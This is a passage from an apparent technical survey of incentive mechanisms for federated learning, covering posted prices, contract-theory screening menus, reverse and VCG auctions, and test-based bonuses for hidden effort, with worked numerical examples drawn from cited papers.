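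Much of that saving probably comes from leaving out the participant with the hardest local problem. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentive Mechanism Design for Unbiased Federated Learning with Randomized Client Participation* that training on a fixed subset of participants can produce a severely biased model if their data are not representative. This could happen here if the expensive hospital is the one with unusual patients.

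The percentages are best read as illustrations, partly because the numbers don't fully fit the theory. The algorithm's rates at thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 are 5.22, 3.48 and 2.60, almost exactly proportional to 1/θ_th, and the baseline's rates follow the same pattern. The condition derived above gives a flatter curve. The rates do fit the simpler response θ = (1 − ν)γ/(r + νT), which Pandey and colleagues use to calculate whether the pricing problem is convex, if T is close to zero.

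All the participants were simulated and chose θ by formula, so the results show that the algorithm solves its equations but not how phone owners or hospitals would react to a posted rate.

### Where the assumptions fail

The most damaging assumption is that the coordinator observes the true θ. Suppose the rate is 1.95, so that an honest participant just breaks even. A participant that trains to 0.5 but reports 0.2 receives 1.56, spends 1.27 and keeps 0.29. A participant that returns the model unchanged and reports 0.18 receives 1.60, spends 1.00 on communication and keeps 0.60. For any given amount of work, the gain from lying is r times the difference between the true θ and the reported one, so raising the rate to encourage accuracy encourages exaggeration just as much. Unless the coordinator can verify the work, it pays for the accuracy participants report, whether or not they achieved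 it.

The coordinator also has to know ν, T and γ for every participant. If it asks them for these values, the participant with the highest minimum among those it intends to keep has a reason to exaggerate, because that minimum sets the rate. Claiming γ = 1.5 instead of 1 raises the minimum for θ = 0.2 from 1.70 to 2.79, though the coordinator may then drop the participant.

The third assumption concerns the number of rounds, which is proportional to 1/(1 − θ) but which Pandey and colleagues approximate as 1 + θ. The approximation is close at θ = 0.2, where it gives 1.2 instead of 1.25, but at θ = 0.5 it gives 1.5 instead of 2. The participant's choice depends on the slope, however, and even at θ = 0.2 the true slope is 1.56 instead of 1. Good work therefore saves more rounds under the exact formula, and the rate that makes θ = 0.2 the best choice falls from 1.70 to 1.09. A participant committed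 to finishing the job would train to θ ≈ 0.32 even for no reward, because less accurate training would prolong the job. The break-even rate rises only from 1.95 to 2.01, so the approximation causes much larger errors in predicting how much accuracy a rate will produce than in predicting who will join.

In all of these calculations, each participant's own θ determines how many rounds it must complete, but the coordinator's formula uses the worst θ in the group. Suppose six hospitals have committed to the whole run at a rate of 1.70, and the worst θ among them sets the number of rounds. If the other five reach 0.2, the sixth's best choice is also 0.2. If the other five stop at 0.5, the sixth can't shorten the training by doing better, so its best choice is 0.5. The hospitals could therefore settle at either 0.2 or 0.5 for the same price, and the coordinator's calculation doesn't show which.

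### Newer leader-follower designs

Recent schemes relax some of these assumptions, though usually one or two at a time.

*DaringFed* (Xin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the coordinator knows participants' computing resources. Participants arrive one by one, and each receives a take-it-or-leave-it reward, which it accepts only if the reward covers its cost. The coordinator learns from who accepts, using optimistic estimates for options it has rarely tried. In tests on four image datasets with simulated arrivals, the full scheme was more accurate than a version with a fixed reward, by 4.1 percentage points on one dataset and by between 0.3 and 1.5 on the other three. However, the reward pays only for participation, and the scheme assumes that participants share a publicly known cost function and differ only in their resources.

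Some such structure seems necessary. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) study a leader that knows nothing about its followers' possible payoffs. They prove that if the leader sees only what followers do, no method guarantees that its average loss, compared with the best fixed strategy, shrinks to zero. If it also learns each follower's type afterward, its total loss grows only with about the square root of the number of rounds, so the average does shrink to zero. This result covers leader-follower games in general, and a simple price that people accept or refuse can be much easier to learn. Still, a coordinator should not expect to find the right rate by trial and error without some idea of participants' costs.

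In *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents*, Pang, Wei and colleagues (2025) address the truthfulness of reports. The coordinator sets the scale of the payments, and participants decide how much effort to put into collecting a more balanced dataset. Each participant's payment depends on a comparison with a randomly chosen peer, and a participant that can't earn a positive surplus makes no effort. The coordinator needs its own validation dataset and must know the form of the cost function, which has the same marginal cost for every participant.

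Other designs account for privacy. Participants can add random noise to their updates to hide individual records, and a larger "privacy budget" means less noise and more exposure. In *FEDBUD* (Liu and Wang, 2026), the coordinator announces a pot of money R for each round, and participants share it in proportion to the logarithm of the product of their data volume and privacy budget. Participants can't see each other's contributions, so each uses an estimate φ of the total. The coordinator still needs everyone's unit costs to set R, and it takes the data volume and noise level as given. *FEDBUD* also has the participation gap. When resource limits don't bind, a participant's best response costs it R/φ, and it breaks even only if its data volume times its privacy budget exceeds e (about 2.72), which is a low threshold for anyone with hundreds of records.

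*JSAM* (2026) assumes the coordinator does not know participants' privacy costs. It adjusts the costs for this missing information and proves that a participant with a higher adjusted cost never receives a larger privacy budget than one with a lower adjusted cost. Truthful cost reporting generally depends on such a property.

### When one price is enough

The cost of a single price depends mainly on how much participants differ. Suppose there are two, with γ = 1 and γ = 2 and everything else as in the table. To bring both to θ = 0.2, the coordinator has to post a price of 3.89. The second participant delivers 0.2 and receives 0.58 more than its cost. The first continues to about 0.1 and receives 3.51, which is 1.69 more than its cost, but its extra accuracy doesn't reduce the number of rounds if the second participant's accuracy determines that number. The coordinator pays 6.62 in total,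 while the cost of bringing both participants to exactly θ = 0.2 is 4.10.

Luo and colleagues measured a similar loss on a hardware prototype. They paid participants for their probability of taking part in each round and compared individual prices with a uniform one under the same budget. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, individual prices cut the time needed to reach a target accuracy by 69%. Participants with higher costs received higher prices, which kept their data in the model. Those that valued the model for their own use could receive less, or even pay to join.

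The loss from equal treatment can be tolerable even in large groups, though. *Equal-Pay Contracts* (2026) studies a related problem, in which an employer hires a team for a joint project and pays everyone the same. In the worst case, the ratio of the employer's best payoff without the equal-pay rule to its best payoff with it grows as log n/log log n, where n is the number of agents. This expression rises only from about 3.0 to 5.3 as n increases from a hundred to a million. A threefold loss is significant, but it is a worst case, and the employer still chooses whom to hire.

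A single price suits a coordinator that deals with thousands of similar phones, can measure the accuracy it pays for, and would spend more on negotiating individual terms than it would save. It can start near the break-even rate for a typical phone, see how many owners join, and adjust. The rate can be approximate because total training time changes little over a wide range of θ. If the coordinator offered one price to six hospitals whose costs differ several-fold, it would overpay the hospital with the lowest costs and might still lose the one with the highest.

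## Offering contracts when participants' costs are hidden

A coordinator that knew each participant's costs could offer each one a separate contract and pay no more than necessary. Asking for those costs doesn't help, because every participant gains by overstating them. The coordinator can instead offer a *screening menu*, a set of contracts that each combine an amount of work with a payment, and let every participant pick one. If the combinations are right, participants with low costs pick contracts for more work and those with high costs pick contracts for less, so each choice reveals the participant's cost type. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe contract theory, which studies such menus, as the most common approach in federated learning with a central server.

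### A menu for two types

Suppose a hospital has either new graphics processors, on which q units of training cost q²/2, or old ones, on which they cost q². The coordinator can't tell which the hospital has, but knows that the two are equally likely. Each unit is worth 10 to the coordinator. Costs and values are in hundreds of euros.

If the coordinator could see each hospital's equipment, it would buy work until the last unit cost 10. It would buy 10 units from a hospital with new processors, at a cost of 50, and 5 units from one with old processors, at a cost of 25. Paying exactly these costs would leave a profit of 50 in the first case and 25 in the second, or 37.5 on average.

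Offering the same two contracts fails when the coordinator can't see which equipment each hospital has. A hospital with new processors makes no profit on the large contract, but the small one pays it 25 for work that costs it 12.5. Both types of hospital therefore take the small contract, and the coordinator's profit falls to 25.

To do better, write the contract for new processors as (q₁, p₁) and the one for old processors as (q₂, p₂), where p is the payment. The menu has to satisfy four conditions:

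- New processors, taking part: p₁ − q₁²/2 ≥ 0
- Old processors, taking part: p₂ − q₂² ≥ 0
- New processors, choosing the right contract: p₁ − q₁²/2 ≥ p₂ − q₂²/2
- Old processors, choosing the right contract: p₂ − q₂² ≥ p₁ − q₁²

The solution takes four steps.

1. The coordinator can ignore the condition that gets the efficient hospital to take part. That hospital could always take the small contract and do the work for less than the inefficient hospital would, so if the inefficient one breaks even, the efficient one does at least as well.
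2. The coordinator lowers p₂ until the inefficient hospital just breaks even, which gives p₂ = q₂². It then lowers p₁ until the efficient hospital is only just willing to take the large contract, which gives p₁ = q₁²/2 + q₂²/2.
3. An inefficient hospital that took the large contract would now end up with (q₂² − q₁²)/2. This is never a gain as long as q₁ is at least as large as q₂.
4. The average profit is ½(10q₁ − q₁²/2 − q₂²/2) + ½(10q₂ − q₂²). It is highest at q₁ = 10 and q₂ = 10/3.

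The optimal menu therefore offers 10 units for 55.56 or 3.33 units for 11.11, and it earns the coordinator 33.33 on average.

The efficient hospital is paid 5.56 more than its cost. This information rent equals q₂²/2, where q₂ is the amount of work in the inefficient hospital's contract, so the coordinator reduces the rent by buying less from the inefficient hospital. Cutting q₂ from 5 to 3.33 costs the coordinator 2.78 if the hospital has old processors, but saves 6.94 in rent if it has new ones. The efficient hospital still does its full 10 units, because the inefficient hospital would not want to take that contract.

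| Offer | Work (new / old) | Payment (new / old) | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs known | 10 / 5 | 50 / 25 | 37.50 |
| Optimal menu | 10 / 3.33 | 55.56 / 11.11 | 33.33 |
| Menu that keeps q₂ = 5 | 10 / 5 | 62.50 / 25 | 31.25 |
| One contract for everybody | 5 / 5 | 25 / 25 | 25.00 |
| Best single rate, 5 per unit | 5 / 2.5 | 25 / 12.50 | 18.75 |

The posted rate does worst, though a registration fee, a tool that the next section covers, would lift its profit to 28.13.

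The coordinator should cut q₂ further when more hospitals have new processors. If nine in ten had them, rent would be the main expense and q₂ would drop to 0.91. If only one in ten had them, q₂ would be 4.74, close to the full-information amount.

### More than two types

With ten cost types, a menu of contracts has to satisfy 10 participation conditions and 90 conditions that stop one type from taking another's contract. Nearly all of these are redundant. The ones that matter are the highest-cost type's participation condition and, for each other type, the condition that stops it from taking the contract of the next higher-cost type. Lower-cost types must also do at least as much work as higher-cost ones.

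*Asynchronous Federated Learning with Incentive Mechanism Based on Contract Theory* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) proves this reduction step by step. If a hospital with middling costs prefers the medium contract to the small one, the difference in pay must cover the cost of its extra work. That difference more than covers the same work at a lower-cost hospital, so the lower-cost hospital also prefers medium to small. If it also prefers large to medium, it must prefer large to small.

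The payments then follow from the bottom up. Ding, Fang and Huang (2020), in *Incentive Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Multi-Dimensional Private Information*, give the formula for costs that rise in proportion to the data used. Number the types from cheapest to most expensive, with cost cᵢ per sample and sᵢ samples in the contract:

payment to type i = cᵢsᵢ + Σⱼ₍ⱼ>ᵢ₎ (cⱼ − cⱼ₋₁)sⱼ.

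Suppose three hospitals have costs of 1, 2 and 4 per thousand samples, and their contracts require 10, 6 and 2 thousand samples respectively. The hospital with the highest cost per sample receives 8, exactly its total cost. The middle one receives 16, including a rent of 4, and the cheapest receives 20, including a rent of 10. *A Renegotiable contract-theoretic incentive mechanism for Federated learning* (2025) also pays the lowest type only its cost.

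Sometimes the amounts that look best for each type are in the wrong order, with a higher-cost type doing more than a lower-cost one. The coordinator then has to give those neighbouring types the same contract. This happened in the simulations in *Incentivizing Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2021), where the two highest-cost types of eight received identical contracts.

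When costs vary continuously, the coordinator can build the rent into the cost itself. *JSAM* replaces a participant's cost c per unit of privacy with a virtual cost:

c + F(c)/f(c),

where F(c) is the probability that a participant's cost is c or less and f(c) is the density of costs at c. The added term reflects the rent that goes to cheaper participants when the coordinator buys more from someone at c. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the virtual cost is 2c, so the coordinator treats a participant with a cost of 0.4 as if it cost 0.8. The same thing happened in the two-type example, where the coordinator acted as if the inefficient hospital's marginal cost were 3q instead of 2q.

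*JSAM* uses virtual costs to decide how often to select each participant. It selects those with the lowest virtual costs most often, gives most of the others an equal chance of selection, and excludes those above a threshold. Because exclusion can bias the model, the scheme penalizes departures from equal selection. In simulations with 100 participants, *JSAM* improved test accuracy by up to 15% over mechanisms that select everybody in proportion to their data.

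### A menu for phones with different data

Kang and colleagues use a screening menu to reward phones for processor speed. A phone's type is its data quality, t = ψ/log(1/ε), where ε is a quality score between 0 and 1 and ψ is a constant. Phones with better data need fewer local iterations. If one iteration at the contracted speed uses energy E and sending the update uses energy S, a phone of type t uses ψE/t + S per round. A phone with good data therefore uses less energy to run at high speed than one with poor data, and the menu relies on this difference.

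The coordinator doesn't know any phone's type, but it knows the share of phones of each type from earlier observations. It values time left before a deadline. Each contract specifies a processor speed and a reward, and the rewards build up from the lowest type:

Rₙ = S + ψE₁/t₁ + Σₖ₌₂ⁿ ψ(Eₖ − Eₖ₋₁)/tₖ.

In a small example with ψ = 1, S = 20 and two types, t₁ = 1 and t₂ = 2, the contracts require E₁ = 30 and E₂ = 80. The low type receives 50, which is its cost. The high type receives 75 and spends 60, so it keeps a rent of 15. It would also keep 15 if it took the low type's contract, so it has no reason to switch.

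The simplified problem that Kang and colleagues print just before this formula mistakenly makes the participation constraint an equality for every type, which would leave no type any rent. In the example, R₂ would be 60, and the phone with good data would take the smaller contract and keep 15. Combined with the condition on neighbouring types, the printed equality forces E to be zero for every type but the highest. Their processor speed would then be zero, which the deadline rules out, so the problem as printed has no solution. The equality should apply only to the lowest type, as it does in the version by Yang, Ji and colleagues. Since the reward formula is right, the mistake probably didn't affect the simulations.

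Those simulations divided MNIST among 100 data owners of ten equally likely types, with local data accuracy between 20% and 92%. Kang and colleagues plotted four of the types, and each did best with the contract meant for it. The coordinator earned more with these contracts than under a leader-follower pricing scheme, and its profit fell when the best available data became less accurate. The paper claims improved learning accuracy, but its three plots cover only profits and utilities, not the accuracy of the trained model.

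Kang and colleagues also found that the coordinator's profit rose with the number of types, whereas Wu and colleagues found that it fell and that participants gained. Both results can be right, depending on what the extra types represent. Dividing the same population more finely lets the coordinator tailor its contracts, which can't reduce its profit because it could still offer the old ones. But if participants really do differ in more ways, they have more to hide, and the coordinator pays more rent.

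### The menu does not check the work

A menu gives participants a reason to reveal their type, but its design assumes that they do the work they sign up for. If nobody checks, a hospital with new processors can sign the large contract, do no training and keep 55.56 instead of 5.56. A hospital with old processors would sign it too, since it could avoid the 100 that the work would cost. The menu then fails both to separate the types and to get the work done.

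The designs above deal with this mostly by assumption. Ding and colleagues, for example, argue that the server knows how much data each participant used because that figure sets the participant's weight in the average, but the participant supplies the figure.

Yang, Ji and colleagues propose contracts that specify an amount of effort, defined as passes over the data multiplied by the number of samples. A participant receives its reward only if its update passes a quality test, and its type is its probability of passing. A participant at the lowest of ten levels passes one time in ten, so the coordinator has to promise it ten times its cost. The test compares updates from participants at the same level by how much they reduced the loss and how out of date they were, and rejects those far below the average.

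In their MNIST simulation with 100 participants, the full scheme reached 90.55% accuracy, compared with 89.3% without the incentive mechanism. When 30 participants trained on deliberately altered labels, the figures were 90.03% and 84.36%. The advantage under attack is substantial, but these attackers corrupted their labels rather than doing less training. The test also relies on each participant's average training loss, which the server can't recompute without the data. A participant that made only one pass over its data and reported a low loss might well go undetected.

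### Several hidden traits at once

Participants usually differ in more than one way. A phone might have a fast processor, a poor connection and an owner who worries about privacy. The argument about neighbouring types depends on ranking participants from lowest to highest cost, and there is no obvious ranking when they differ in several traits.

Wu and colleagues restore the order by adding up the costs. In their model, computing, communication and privacy costs all change in proportion to the amount of data used, so the marginal cost of a sample is a single number:

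computing cost − communication saving + privacy cost.

Communication counts as a saving because participants spend the rest of each round sending their updates, so more computing leaves less time for transmission. Two values of each trait give eight types, which the coordinator can rank by this total and treat like any other list of types. A phone with high computing and low privacy costs gets the same contract as one with low computing and high privacy costs if their totals match. This does no harm here because the coordinator cares only about how much data it gets.

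The problem for Ding and colleagues is harder, because their participants differ in cost per sample, c, and in communication delay, d. Delay matters to the coordinator in its own right, since slow rounds mean fewer rounds. In their bound, accuracy loss is proportional to 1/√X + d/T, where X is the total number of samples processed and T is the time available. If A is the weight on accuracy, the coordinator first chooses X to minimise A/√X + cX. Substituting the best X gives the cost of hiring only participants of one type:

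A × d/T + 1.89 × A^(2/3) × c^(1/3).

The two traits now combine into one score, which is about 675 × (d + c^(1/3)) with Ding and colleagues' parameters. Without the factor of 675, their five types score as follows.

| Type | Delay d | Cube root of cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| B | 4.0 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| C | 1.3 | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| D | 7.5 | 3.6 | 11.1 |
| E | 8.5 | 5.6 | 14.1 |

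If the coordinator knows everyone's type, it hires only type A and pays exactly A's cost. It can do just as well if it knows how many participants of each type there are but not which is which. It sets the deadline at 1.5 and pays A's cost per sample. B has a lower cost but is too slow to meet the deadline, and C is fast enough but would lose money at that price. Since neither can profit by posing as A, no participant earns a rent.

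Missing information becomes a serious disadvantage when the coordinator knows only the probability of each type, because there may be no A at all. If each type has a probability of 20%, this happens 33% of the time with five participants and 0.4% of the time with 25. A coordinator with few participants should therefore make an offer that several types will accept, which means allowing for the slowest of them and covering the highest of their costs. With three participants, Ding and colleagues' best simple contract includes A, B, D and E but leaves out C, although C ranks third. This is because adding the longest delay to the highest cube root of cost gives a lower total for A, B, D and E (14.1) than for A, B, C and D (14.6).

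Ding and colleagues report that their contracts cut the coordinator's cost by up to 73.72% compared with a uniform contract. This figure follows from the parameters. Under the uniform contract, the coordinator waits for the slowest type of participant and pays enough for the most expensive type, so the score is 8.5 + 7.1 = 15.6. The score under their contracts is 4.1, which is 73.72% lower. A coordinator would rarely choose such a generous uniform contract, so the comparison overstates the benefit of their contracts. When they trained an image classifier with 500 participants, the saving was up to 45.69% with 10 local updates per round and 37.37% with 50.

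Hiring a single type is also safe only because they assume that everybody's data come from the same distribution.

### Menus for unequal numbers of local updates

A coordinator can also let participants do different numbers of local updates, so that fast machines do more and slow ones don't hold up the round. Yang, Cui and Cheung design a menu of contracts for this in *Contract Design for Adaptive Federated Learning*. Participants differ in the cost of an update and in how much an update contributes to the global model. Model error is one divided by the square root of total contribution, and the coordinator minimises a weighted sum of error and payments.

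In their solution, the coordinator hires only the type with the highest ratio of contribution to cost and pays it exactly its cost. They prove that hiding the types doesn't change this outcome. Ding and colleagues' result is similar, but the reason here is weaker. In Ding and colleagues' model, a deadline keeps out slow, low-cost participants, whereas here nothing keeps out participants whose costs are low but who contribute little. A participant's contribution doesn't affect its own payoff, so two participants with equal costs value every contract equally. When the payment exactly covers their cost, both are indifferent between signing and staying away, and the proof relies on the low contributor staying away.

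The difference could be large. Using the parameters from the paper's simulations, with contribution levels of 1 to 5, suppose that 40 participants at each level share the lowest cost. The coordinator's total cost is 1.39 if only the best 40 sign and 2.86 if all 200 do. A small bonus added to make sure the best 40 joined would attract the other 160 too.

This limitation applies to menus generally, because they can separate participants only by traits that change how much a contract is worth to the participant. Kang and colleagues can screen for data quality because, in their model, a phone with good data uses less energy. Rare cases can make a hospital's slides valuable to the classifier but may save the hospital nothing. In that case, the coordinator has to measure their value itself.

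### Buying work through a reverse auction

A coordinator that knows too little to write a menu of contracts can have participants compete in a reverse auction, where sellers name their prices for a job and a single buyer chooses among them.

Suppose three hospitals bid 3, 5 and 8 for the same job. The hospital that bid 3 wins, but the coordinator pays it 5, the second-lowest bid. Tu and colleagues describe the original version of this rule, the Vickrey auction, in which the highest-bidding buyer wins and pays the second-highest bid.

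Under this rule, bidding one's true cost is a dominant strategy. A hospital's bid affects whether it wins but not what it is paid, which is the lowest rival bid. It therefore wants to win exactly when the lowest rival bid is above its own cost, and bidding its true cost achieves that. The hospital with a cost of 3 gains nothing by bidding 4, since it would still be paid 5, and if it bid 6 it would lose the job and its profit of 2. If the hospital with a cost of 8 bid 2, it would win, be paid 3 and lose 5. If the coordinator paid the winner its own bid, the cheapest hospital would try to bid just under 5, which would require a good guess about its rivals' bids.

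The winner receives 2 more than its cost, so the buyer also pays an information rent in an auction, but here the size of the rent depends on competition. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the winner's expected rent is 2.5 with three bidders and 1 with nine. The rule also depends on the bidders acting separately. The hospital with a cost of 5 loses anyway, so it could bid 8 as a favour to the winner, which would raise the winner's payment from 5 to 8.

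With several jobs, the coordinator should pay every winner the lowest losing bid. Suppose it needs two hospitals, and the three lowest bids are 3, 5 and 8, with both winners bidding their true costs. Each winner should receive 8. If each were paid the next bid up, the hospital with a cost of 3 would receive only 5. It could do better by bidding 6, which would make it the second winner and raise its payment to 8.

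The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule covers this case and many others. The coordinator chooses the combination of participants with the highest total surplus, meaning value minus costs. It then pays each winner its bid plus the amount its participation adds to that surplus. Without the hospital that bids 3, the coordinator would have to use the one that bids 8, which would cost 5 more, so it pays the first hospital 3 + 5 = 8. A winner can't change its payment by bidding higher, because a higher bid reduces its contribution to the surplus by the same amount.

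VCG requires the coordinator to find the best combination exactly. That is easy for identical jobs, but Tu and colleagues note that it is generally intractable when participants bid on bundles of different resources. Approximate methods can remove the incentive to be truthful unless the designer adjusts the payments to match.

### Auctions for quality

An auction that selects participants only by price favors those that plan to do the least work, even if everyone bids their true costs. A hospital that intends to return the model unchanged has almost no costs, so it can honestly bid close to zero and win.

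A scoring rule lets the coordinator weigh quality against price. Suppose the hospitals with costs of 3, 5 and 8 do work worth 10, 14 and 15 to the coordinator. The surpluses are 7, 9 and 7, so the second hospital should win even though the first has a lower price. VCG pays the second hospital 5 + (9 − 7) = 7.

This works if the coordinator knows the values of 10, 14 and 15. If it relies on the hospitals' own claims, the first hospital can say its work is worth 20. Its apparent surplus is then 17, so it wins and receives 3 + (17 − 9) = 11 for work worth 10. The coordinator can prevent this by measuring the work afterwards and paying its measured value minus the best surplus available from the others. The first hospital would then receive 10 − 9 = 1, less than its cost of 3, so it would do better to tell the truth. But this requires a trustworthy measurement, as a menu does.

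*Privacy as Commodity* (2026) designs an auction in which a participant's cost is its price per unit of privacy multiplied by the number of units it gives up. A rule that makes participants report the price honestly may still let them gain by misreporting the number of units, so the paper treats truthful reporting of that number as a separate requirement.

Many proposed auctions rely on claims about quality. Tu and colleagues describe one in which each phone's bid lists its local accuracy, resources and energy costs. In simulations, this auction produced a total surplus 400% larger than a fixed price did. Another, a procurement version of VCG, heavily penalises participants that fail to supply the data they promised. A third ranks bidders by price per unit of reputation. Reputation is based on past performance instead of promises, but newcomers have no record.

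*Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a VCG-style auction to select vehicles. The coordinator tracks how much data from each category training has used. If training has used 5,000 images of cars and 2,000 of cyclists, vehicles with images of cyclists become more valuable. Each vehicle reports how many samples it holds in each category and pays a deposit that discourages it from leaving before delivering its update. In simulations, the scheme needed 20% to 75% as many rounds as other methods to reach its target accuracy.

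The score still depends on what data vehicles report having. Tan and colleagues argue that lying is hard to profit from, because a driver doesn't know which categories are scarce in a given round. That makes lying riskier, but it can still be profitable, since a driver might reasonably guess that cyclists are rarer than cars, and the coordinator never sees the images.

### Choosing between a menu and an auction

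| | Screening menu | Reverse auction with VCG payments |
|---|---|---|
| What the coordinator must know about costs | The possible cost functions and how common each type is | Nothing in advance |
| Number of participants needed | One is enough | More than the number of jobs |
| Amount of work | Varies with the participant's type | Fixed, unless bids cover several amounts |
| What limits the rent | Less work for expensive types | Competition |
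| Quality of the work | Needs a check | Needs a check |

Misjudging costs can reduce the coordinator's profit more than misjudging how common each type is. In the two-type example, suppose only one hospital in ten has new processors, but the coordinator believes that half of them do. Its menu earns 24.44 instead of the best possible 26.32, a loss of about 7%. Now suppose it has the shares right but believes the inefficient hospital's cost is q² when it is really 1.1q². The small contract pays 11.11 for work that costs 12.22, so the hospital refuses it, and the average profit drops by a third, from 33.33 to 22.22. Adding 1.11 to both payments would have prevented this at little expense. A coordinator that isn't sure of the costs should therefore pay somewhat more than the break-even amount.

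An auction avoids such errors because the bids reveal the costs. A coordinator that knows how costs are distributed can do better by also setting a maximum price. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and the job is worth 10, the virtual cost is twice the true cost, so the best maximum is 5. The maximum limits the winner's rent when rivals' costs are high, but the coordinator buys nothing if every hospital's cost is above 5.

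For thousands of phones, a menu is usually more practical. The coordinator can learn the common types from earlier rounds, and each owner only has to pick from a short list. An auction suits a one-off project with enough interchangeable bidders. Both are difficult to use with six hospitals. Six are too few to estimate the distribution of costs, and if the classifier needs patients from all of them, there is no competition to hold down their bids. The coordinator may do better to inspect the hospitals' equipment and staffing before negotiating, because it no longer has to pay a rent for any cost it can verify.

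## Paying for hidden effort when results can be tested

Menus and auctions both need somebody to check the work. In the simplest case, the coordinator has a held-out test set of images with trusted labels that no participant has seen. The test is noisy, so a well-trained model sometimes fails and a neglected one sometimes passes. Paying participants based on their results can still make full effort worthwhile, but the cost to the coordinator depends on how well the test distinguishes well-trained models from neglected ones.

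### The smallest bonus that works

Let proper training cost a hospital 2, in thousands of euros, and skipping it cost nothing. A properly trained model passes the test with probability 0.9 and a neglected one with probability 0.5. The coordinator pays a bonus b for a pass and nothing for a fail. The hospital prefers to train if

0.9b − 2 ≥ 0.5b,

so b must be at least 2/0.4 = 5. In general,

smallest bonus = cost of effort / (pass rate with effort − pass rate without it).

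The hospital then expects 4.5, which is 2.5 more than its cost. The coordinator has to pay this rent because the hospital could expect the same amount (0.5 × 5) for doing nothing. If effort raised the pass rate only from 0.5 to 0.7, the bonus would double to 10 and the rent to 5.

An upfront fee of 2.5 removes the rent. The hospital pays the fee whether or not it trains, so the fee doesn't affect that choice, but it leaves an honest hospital just breaking even. A slightly larger bonus makes the hospital prefer honest work to both shirking and staying out. With the weaker test, a fee of 5 removes the rent, and the coordinator's net cost is again 2. Harris and Raviv (1979) reached a similar general result, that monitoring brings no gain when the agent is indifferent to risk.

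### Setting the pass mark

Real tests give a score, and the coordinator has to decide which scores to reward. *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) proves that with two levels of effort, the contract with the smallest maximum payment pays a fixed bonus for any score that is more likely with effort than without. The bonus is the extra cost of effort divided by the total variation distance, which is the most that effort changes the probability of any set of scores. For a pass-or-fail test, this is the formula above.

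The distance grows with the number of test images. The numbers below are for training that raises a model's true accuracy from 80% to 85% and again costs 2.

| Test images | Pass mark | Pass rate with effort / without | Bonus | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.54 / 0.38 | 11.9 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 83 | 0.76 / 0.27 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 826 | 0.98 / 0.02 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Saig and colleagues found the same pattern in learning curves from MNIST, though the required budget stayed above the cost of the work. The table assumes that images are independent, but a model tends to get patches from one patient right or wrong together, so 1,000 patches from ten patients make a much weaker test than 1,000 independent images.

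This rule suits a coordinator with a fixed budget, but it doesn't minimise average pay. With 100 images, a pass mark of 90 and a bonus of 21.3 would cut expected pay from 3.1 to 2.1, because a neglected model almost never scores 90. But an honest hospital would miss that mark nine times out of ten.

Setting the pass mark slightly too high can also remove the incentive. If careful training reaches only 84%, the chance of passing a mark of 83 drops to 0.67. Effort then adds about 1.6 to expected pay and costs 2, so the hospital makes no effort. Saig and colleagues saw this when they estimated learning curves from small pilot datasets. Underestimating the achievable accuracy did modest harm, but even a slight overestimate led the agent to use the smallest dataset it could. A coordinator should therefore set the mark a little low and the bonus a little high.

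Paying in proportion to the score removes the need for a pass mark. *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning* (Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows that this works even with a single test image, because a risk-neutral participant cares only about its average score. If the avoidable error shrinks as 1/√n with n training samples, the paper's contract secures at least 70% of what the coordinator could earn with full information. If the error shrinks more slowly, the coordinator still gets at least 63%.

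But the guarantee covers the coordinator's whole payoff, including accuracy that takes little effort, so it can hold even when the pay far exceeds the cost of the work. In the example, effort adds five percentage points, so to get that effort the coordinator must pay 2/0.05 = 40 times the accuracy, or 34 for work that costs 2. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues rule out negative payments, so the coordinator can't fix this by paying only for accuracy above 80%, since a hospital that scored lower would owe money.

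### Who loses from a noisy test

A small clinic may not have 2.5 for a deposit, and few phone owners would leave one. If the clinic can pay at most 1, it keeps the other 1.5 as rent, and a better test then saves the coordinator money. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting*, study this case and note that the saving is hard to quantify because economists typically cannot solve for the optimal contract.

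Even a rich hospital may dislike the gamble. With a fee of 2.5 and a bonus of 5, an honest hospital has a 90% chance of gaining 0.5 and a 10% chance of losing 4.5. With the weaker test, it has a 70% chance of gaining 3 and a 30% chance of losing 7. Both gambles average zero, but a risk-averse hospital wants compensation for either, and more for the second.

Hospitals with unusual patients fare worst. If the test set contains few cases like theirs, careful training might raise their pass rate only from 0.5 to 0.6. That raises the expected payment by 0.5, but the training costs 2, so a hospital that trains carefully loses 1.5 on average after the fee. The coordinator can add such cases to the test or set a separate pass mark, provided it learns about the unusual cases from someone other than the hospital.

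A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. In the example with 100 images, a neglected model passes with probability 0.27. If a hospital may submit five neglected models whose scores vary independently, at least one passes with probability 0.79, which is higher than an honest hospital's chance of passing with a single attempt. If every hospital gets five attempts, the smallest bonus rises from 4.1 to nearly 10. A similar problem arises over many rounds if a hospital keeps whichever changes happen to raise its score.

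The coordinator can keep a trainer from fitting its model to the test cases by having the cases chosen after the model is finished. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the trainer publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its finished model before the auditor chooses the cases. Each test then needs fresh cases, and somebody has to label them.

Training runs open to anyone on the internet already pay participants based on test results. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2025) describes Gauntlet, which paid participants in cryptocurrency for helping to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model. A validator measures the shared model's loss on small batches of data before and after applying a participant's update. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes a larger run that also compares the improvement on the participant's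 assigned data with the improvement on other data. An update that helps more on the other data earns a negative score, which discourages copying. The resulting 72-billion-parameter model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 65.6% for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B.

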